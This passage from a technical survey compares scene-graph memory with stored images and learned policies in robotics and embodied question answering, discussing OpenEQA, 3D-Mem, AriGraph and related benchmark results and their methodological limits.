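With $p = 0.8$, all five steps succeed only 33% of the time without checks. With $\alpha = 0.93$ and five attempts, $p^*$ is 0.98 and all five steps succeed about 91% of the time. These estimates come from the formula, not from measurements, and they assume that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is too optimistic if the cause of a failure persists. For example, if the graph has the wrong position for a cup behind a kettle, the robot may reach for the wrong spot five times.

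The value of 0.93 comes from a test on 90 moments from recordings of three robots, in which the checking model judged 84 correctly. In all six errors it reported a success that hadn't happened, for two of 30 failed actions and four of 30 unfinished ones. A false success is more harmful than a false failure because the robot doesn't try again. In Thea, it also allows the software to change the graph, so a robot whose gripper missed a cup may record that it is holding the cup and plan its next steps accordingly.

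## Comparing a graph with stored images and learned policies

A robot that plans well with a graph might do just as well without one. It could store its camera images and have a VLM search them whenever it needs a fact, or it could use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements. The most informative experiments give several systems the same task and change only what each one remembers. Few do this exactly, because changing the kind of memory usually brings other changes.

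### Answering questions about a place

Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues (2024), in *OpenEQA*, collected 1,636 questions about more than 180 real places, mostly homes and offices. One example is "Where did I leave my paper bag?" In the main test, a system receives a recorded tour of the place, with colour images, depth images and camera positions, and answers in its own words. GPT-4 then compares the answer with a person's answer and rates it from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). If $\sigma_i$ is the rating for question $i$ and there are $N$ questions, the score is

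$$C = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sigma_i - 1}{4},$$

so an answer rated 3 counts for half. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4's ratings matched those of human judges almost as closely as the judges matched each other.

| What the system received | Score |
|---|---|
| The question only (GPT-4) | 33.5 |
| A ConceptGraphs scene graph as text (GPT-4) | 36.5 |
| A Sparse Voxel Map scene graph as text (GPT-4) | 38.9 |
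| Captions of 50 images (GPT-4) | 43.6 |
| The 50 images themselves (GPT-4V, on 500 of the questions) | 49.6 |
| The whole tour as a video (people) | 86.8 |

Software built both graphs from the tour's images. With the ConceptGraphs graph, GPT-4 scored only three points higher than with no information about the place. In a second test, the system had to explore a simulated home before answering, and the same graph scored 34.4, slightly below the 35.5 scored from the question alone. Majumdar and colleagues were surprised that the graphs did no better than image captions even on questions about space.

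These models date from 2023, so the scores are of historical interest. The comparison also has two weaknesses. The captions in the ConceptGraphs graph came from an older version of LLaVA than the image captions. And when a system declined to answer, the researchers substituted GPT-4's guess from the question alone. Systems that gave GPT-4 text declined up to 55% of the time, while GPT-4V declined at most 12%. The graphs' scores therefore include many guesses based on what homes are usually like. The scores would probably be lower without these guesses, because a refusal would then count as a wrong answer.

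### What a caption leaves out

*3D-Mem* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) uses the question of whether a coffee table would fit in front of an armchair to show what a scene graph loses. The graph contains a box around each object and a few relations such as (armchair_1, next_to, lamp_1). A box doesn't show which side of the armchair is the front, and the space between two boxes may not be empty, because the detector could have missed a plant there. A single photograph usually shows both which way the armchair faces and whether the space is clear.

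Software also writes the captions before anyone asks a question, so a caption such as "a white microwave on a counter" doesn't show whether the microwave's door is open. Because the captions come from the images, they can't contain more information about the answer than all the images together. But GPT-4V received only 50 images, while the software built the graph from more of the tour and from depth data, so the graph could have included an object that none of the 50 images showed. Judging by the scores, this advantage was probably smaller than the loss of detail.

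*3D-Mem* keeps images and uses a list of objects to organise them. It first detects objects and merges repeated sightings, as ConceptGraphs does. It then looks for one image that shows every object. If there is none, it splits the objects into two groups by their position on the floor and tries again with each group, until every group fits into one image. The system stores these images, called snapshots, along with the objects in each. When the system receives a question, GPT-4o picks the ten most relevant object types from the list and is given only the snapshots that contain them. On average, the system reduced about 40 images to 11 snapshots and passed three of them to GPT-4o.

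Yang and colleagues compared the snapshots with an object graph by replacing the snapshots with cropped pictures of single objects and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They ran both versions on 184 of the OpenEQA questions that require exploration.

| Type of question | Cropped objects | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Where an object is | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Spatial relations | 32.9 | 43.4 |
| Attributes, such as colour | 50.8 | 47.7 |
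| State, such as open or closed | 68.5 | 69.4 |
| All seven types | 47.2 | 52.6 |

Both versions kept pictures, so the difference comes from losing an object's surroundings, not from turning pictures into words. The snapshots helped most with questions about location and space. For colour and state, a picture of the object alone was about as good. Each type has only about 26 questions, so the scores by type are rough. The overall gap is also uncertain, because a score on 184 questions has a standard error of about three points.

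A second benchmark, GOAT-Bench, gave a similar result. A simulated robot had to find a series of objects in a building, and it found 69.1% of 278 targets with snapshots and 61.5% with cropped images of objects. When the researchers cleared the snapshots after each target, the rate fell to 58.6%. So on this benchmark, keeping the snapshots between targets helped somewhat more than using snapshots instead of crops.

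### Newer results and longer recordings

Newer systems also combine a structure of objects with images. *Memory Tree Guided Key Frame Querying for Efficient 3D Question Answering* (2026) arranges objects in a tree and uses it to choose which images GPT-4o receives. On OpenEQA, this method improved on GPT-4o with evenly spaced images by more than 10% in every category, and it also beat the snapshot method. GPT-4o reads colours, states and small details from the images, not from the tree.

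*GraphPad* (2025) keeps the graph but lets the model update it while working on a question. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this scored 55.3 on OpenEQA, compared with 52.3 for the same model using images. However, its table lists GPT-4V at 55.3, while Majumdar and colleagues measured 49.6. That 5.7-point difference for the same baseline is almost twice the 3-point gain from the graph. In the 3D-Mem experiments, snapshots scored 57.2 with about three images per question, while three evenly spaced images scored 48.1.

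*GraphEQA* (2024) reports that a graph and a few relevant images beat a VLM with 50 evenly spaced images. But the graph system also chose where to explore based on the question, while the VLM system explored at random, so the graph system may have won because it reached the right room.

A graph should help more on long recordings than on OpenEQA. A VLM can read all the images of a short tour at once, and *BridgeEQA* (2025) notes that this simple method has consistently been the strongest baseline. It expects the method to struggle with large collections, because models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input. *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (2025) argues that graphs also help with speed. Its system retrieves a small part of a graph, so the answering time stays roughly constant as the video gets longer, while a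 VLM that reads every image slows down.

Searching a graph can be fast but less accurate than searching the images directly. The same paper tested retrieval with 193 questions about recordings of up to 103 images. Searching the graph alone scored 53.2, while an image encoder that matched questions directly with images scored 62.2. Graph search also did worse on the three other measures the paper reports for both methods.

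### Memory in text games

Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues (2024), in *AriGraph*, compared kinds of memory in text adventure games. These have no cameras, so errors in recognising objects play no part. A language model builds the graph as it plays:

1. It reads the new description and writes triples such as (knife, is_in, kitchen).
2. Software finds the stored triples about the same things, and the model marks those that are now out of date.
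3. Software deletes the outdated triples, adds the new ones and stores the full text of the description, linked to its triples.

To use the memory, the software finds triples related to the current plan and follows their links to others. It then looks for useful old descriptions. If a description has $N$ triples and the search found $n$ of them, its relevance is

$$\text{rel} = \frac{n}{N}\log_2 N.$$

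A description with eight triples scores 1.5 if the search found four of them, and one with two triples scores 1 if it found both. A description with a single triple scores 0, because its text probably adds nothing to the triple.

Anokhin and colleagues tried the same GPT-4 agent with five other types of memory. The first two were the full history of the game and a running summary. The third retrieved the old descriptions most similar to the current situation. The fourth also weighed how recent and important each memory was, and the fifth added notes from earlier failed attempts.

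In the game Treasure Hunt, the player searches 12 rooms for keys, and a note with each key tells where to look for the next. The agent with the graph finished in about 50 moves, and none of the others finished. It also completed a version with 36 rooms and seven keys. In a cooking game where one mistake ends the attempt, every other agent failed except one with notes from an earlier try. The graph agent's lead was smaller but clear in a game about returning misplaced items to their rooms, where the best human players did better.

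These results somewhat overstate the value of the graph. Each agent played a game five times, and the researchers averaged the best three runs, which hides some failures. Only the agent with the graph could type "go to" and a distant room, and have software work out the route from the triples. Software also used the graph to list exits the agent had not tried. A plain list of rooms and exits would support both functions, so part of the lead may come from easier navigation. The full history was only about 14,000 tokens long after 150 moves, which current models handle easily, so an agent given the full history would probably do better today.

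The triples were not enough by themselves, either. In the cooking game, the agent needed the wording of the recipe, which it got from the stored descriptions. As with the snapshots, the graph helped the software find the original record, which contained the details.

Anokhin and colleagues also tested the memory in NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. An agent that received only a description of the current room scored 342 points on average, and adding the graph raised this to 593. An agent that received everything known about the level scored 675. Each average comes from three runs whose scores varied widely, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

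### Policies that receive a graph instead of an image

In all these tests, the memory served a language model or a VLM. In *Compose by Focus*, Qi, Chen and Yang (2025) instead gave a graph directly to the network that moves a robot's arm. They trained it on 100 demonstrations of each of 13 simple skills, such as placing a cube in a bin, with each demonstration showing only one skill. The test required several skills in a row, in scenes with more objects.

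At each step of a task, a vision-language model (VLM) names the objects that matter, and a segmentation network finds them in the camera image. Each object becomes a node that stores its compressed 3D shape. The VLM also names the links between objects, such as "inside" or "next". A graph neural network condenses the nodes and links into one list of numbers. A diffusion policy then uses these numbers to turn random movements into useful ones through repeated small corrections.

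The researchers trained three other policies on the same demonstrations. One received images and another 3D points. The third was π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps images and an instruction directly to movements. Its developers had pretrained it on large robot datasets. All the policies could use the same high-level planning. The table shows the average share of skills that each policy completed in 50 simulated trials per task.

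| Combined task | Images | 3D points | π0 | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the cubes in a bin | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Sort objects by colour | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Stack blocks under conditions | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Pull and push with tools | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Use tools around obstacles | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

The policies with images and 3D points scored between 0.92 and 1.0 on single skills, about the same as the graph policy, so their failures on the combined tasks come from the new scenes rather than the skills. π0 is a weaker comparison because it scored only 0.26 on the tool skills even when it performed them separately. It also dates from 2024, and learned policies have improved since.

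Unlike the other policies, the graph policy receives the links between objects, and it receives only the objects that matter. Filtering out the rest could explain much of the gain, since an unfamiliar object on the table changes an image but not the graph. An image policy might gain a lot if software first blanked out everything irrelevant. Qi and colleagues tested the system with parts removed and report that every component was important, but the results table doesn't separate the effect of the links from that of the filter. Filtering is also risky because the policy can't avoid an obstacle that the VLM leaves out of the graph.

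### The full bottle and the empty one

Rotondi and colleagues describe vision-language-action models (VLAs) as acting only on the current image and the instruction, and argue that a graph could supply information missing from both. For example, a metal bottle that the robot filled earlier looks the same as an empty one. If the graph has stored the state "full", the policy can expect the extra weight when carrying the bottle, grip harder and avoid tilting it.

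A policy that receives only one image does need a memory, but the memory need not be a graph. An image from the moment of filling or a written note that the bottle is full would also work. A graph helps more if two identical bottles stand on the counter, because the software must track which one the robot filled. However, the software can confuse identical objects, as it did with the two mugs, and the stored state is wrong if somebody drinks the water.

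The robot can also find out whether the bottle is full by lifting it. If the bottle holds 0.75 litres, the water adds 750 grams, which is about 20 times the average error when Lin and colleagues weighed objects using joint torque. The stored fact is therefore most useful before the robot touches the bottle, when it has to choose its grip.

Memory is a weak point for policies that learn from images. Giving a policy a longer history of images makes training harder, partly because the policy may learn to rely on coincidences in the demonstrations. *Expanding Spatial and Temporal Context for Robotic Imitation Learning With Scene Graphs* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a graph as an alternative to the longer history. In simulation, a Spot robot had to throw a box in the trash or heat a cup of tea. The tea task involved opening a microwave, fetching a cup and putting it inside, and the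 longest version took about 1,000 steps.

The graph has a node for each object that matters to the task, with its appearance, its outline in the current image and its position in the room. When a cup leaves the camera's view, the software clears the outline but keeps the position, on the assumption that nobody has moved the cup. The policy can then make the robot walk back to the cup even though the camera can't see it.

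Qian and colleagues compared this with three policies. One received only the current images, another received the same kind of object nodes but only for objects in view, and the third received ten past images instead of one. The second comparison best isolates the effect of memory, because the two policies differ mainly in whether they keep nodes for objects out of view. If the ten images are consecutive, they cover only about 1% of the longest task, so the third policy is a limited test of image memory. The researchers report that the graph substantially improved performance, particularly in tasks that require reasoning over long periods.

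Even this experiment doesn't test the bottle argument. The nodes store an object's appearance and position but not whether it is full, so a full and an empty steel bottle would differ only in position. Qi and colleagues' graph wouldn't help either, because it is rebuilt from the current images. Qian and colleagues' graph also has no explicit links. The network must infer relations from the positions, which makes the graph closer to a list of objects on a map than to a knowledge graph with triples.

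A robot could add the triple (bottle_3, state, full) to such a memory. Rotondi and colleagues consider it an open question how to pass such facts to a VLA. The options they list are text, a small part of the graph, or numerical features that the network learns to use. They also suggest that software could link a phrase such as "the bottle on the shelf" to one node in the graph before the robot moves, so that a person or program could check the choice. They suggest that software could use the stored facts to check an action's preconditions as well.

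### Why the comparison is hard to settle

Researchers usually measure graph quality and task success separately, often on different datasets. For this reason, Rotondi and colleagues call evaluation the most systemic problem in the field. If one test finds that 60% of a graph's links are correct, and another finds that a robot completes 80% of its tasks in a different building, we can't tell how many of the robot's failures came from wrong links, or whether it used the links at all. In manipulation tests, the robot often uses the graph mainly to locate the object it should pick up, so most of the graph's contents don't affect the score.

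AriGraph has the same gap. Anokhin and colleagues didn't measure how accurate their graph was, because a model can write the same fact in many ways and extra triples can sometimes help. The tests that removed parts of OntoPlan didn't vary the quality of its graph. A complete test would run the same robot through the same rooms using a graph built from sensor data, an error-free graph, and stored images. Comparing the two graphs would show how much perception errors hurt the robot's performance, and comparing the sensor-built graph with the images would show whether the graph was worth building.

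Changing a system's memory often changes its output too, so Wu and colleagues could compare only how fast the errors of the Relational World Model and DreamerV3 grew. A system without a graph still has stored knowledge, as the VLMs' estimates of mass showed. The tests with VLMs and language models therefore compare ways of remembering a particular place more than ways of storing general facts.

Many of the differences are also small compared with the noise. The standard errors in OpenEQA imply that the score for a single question varies by about 40 points. Reliably detecting a five-point difference between two systems would take about 1,000 questions for each, or fewer if both tend to fail on the same questions. The comparison of snapshots with cropped objects used 184 questions. Tests on real robots are smaller still, because each trial takes time and someone has to reset the room. With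 20 trials, as in Thea's tabletop tasks, a difference of 10 percentage points is two successes.
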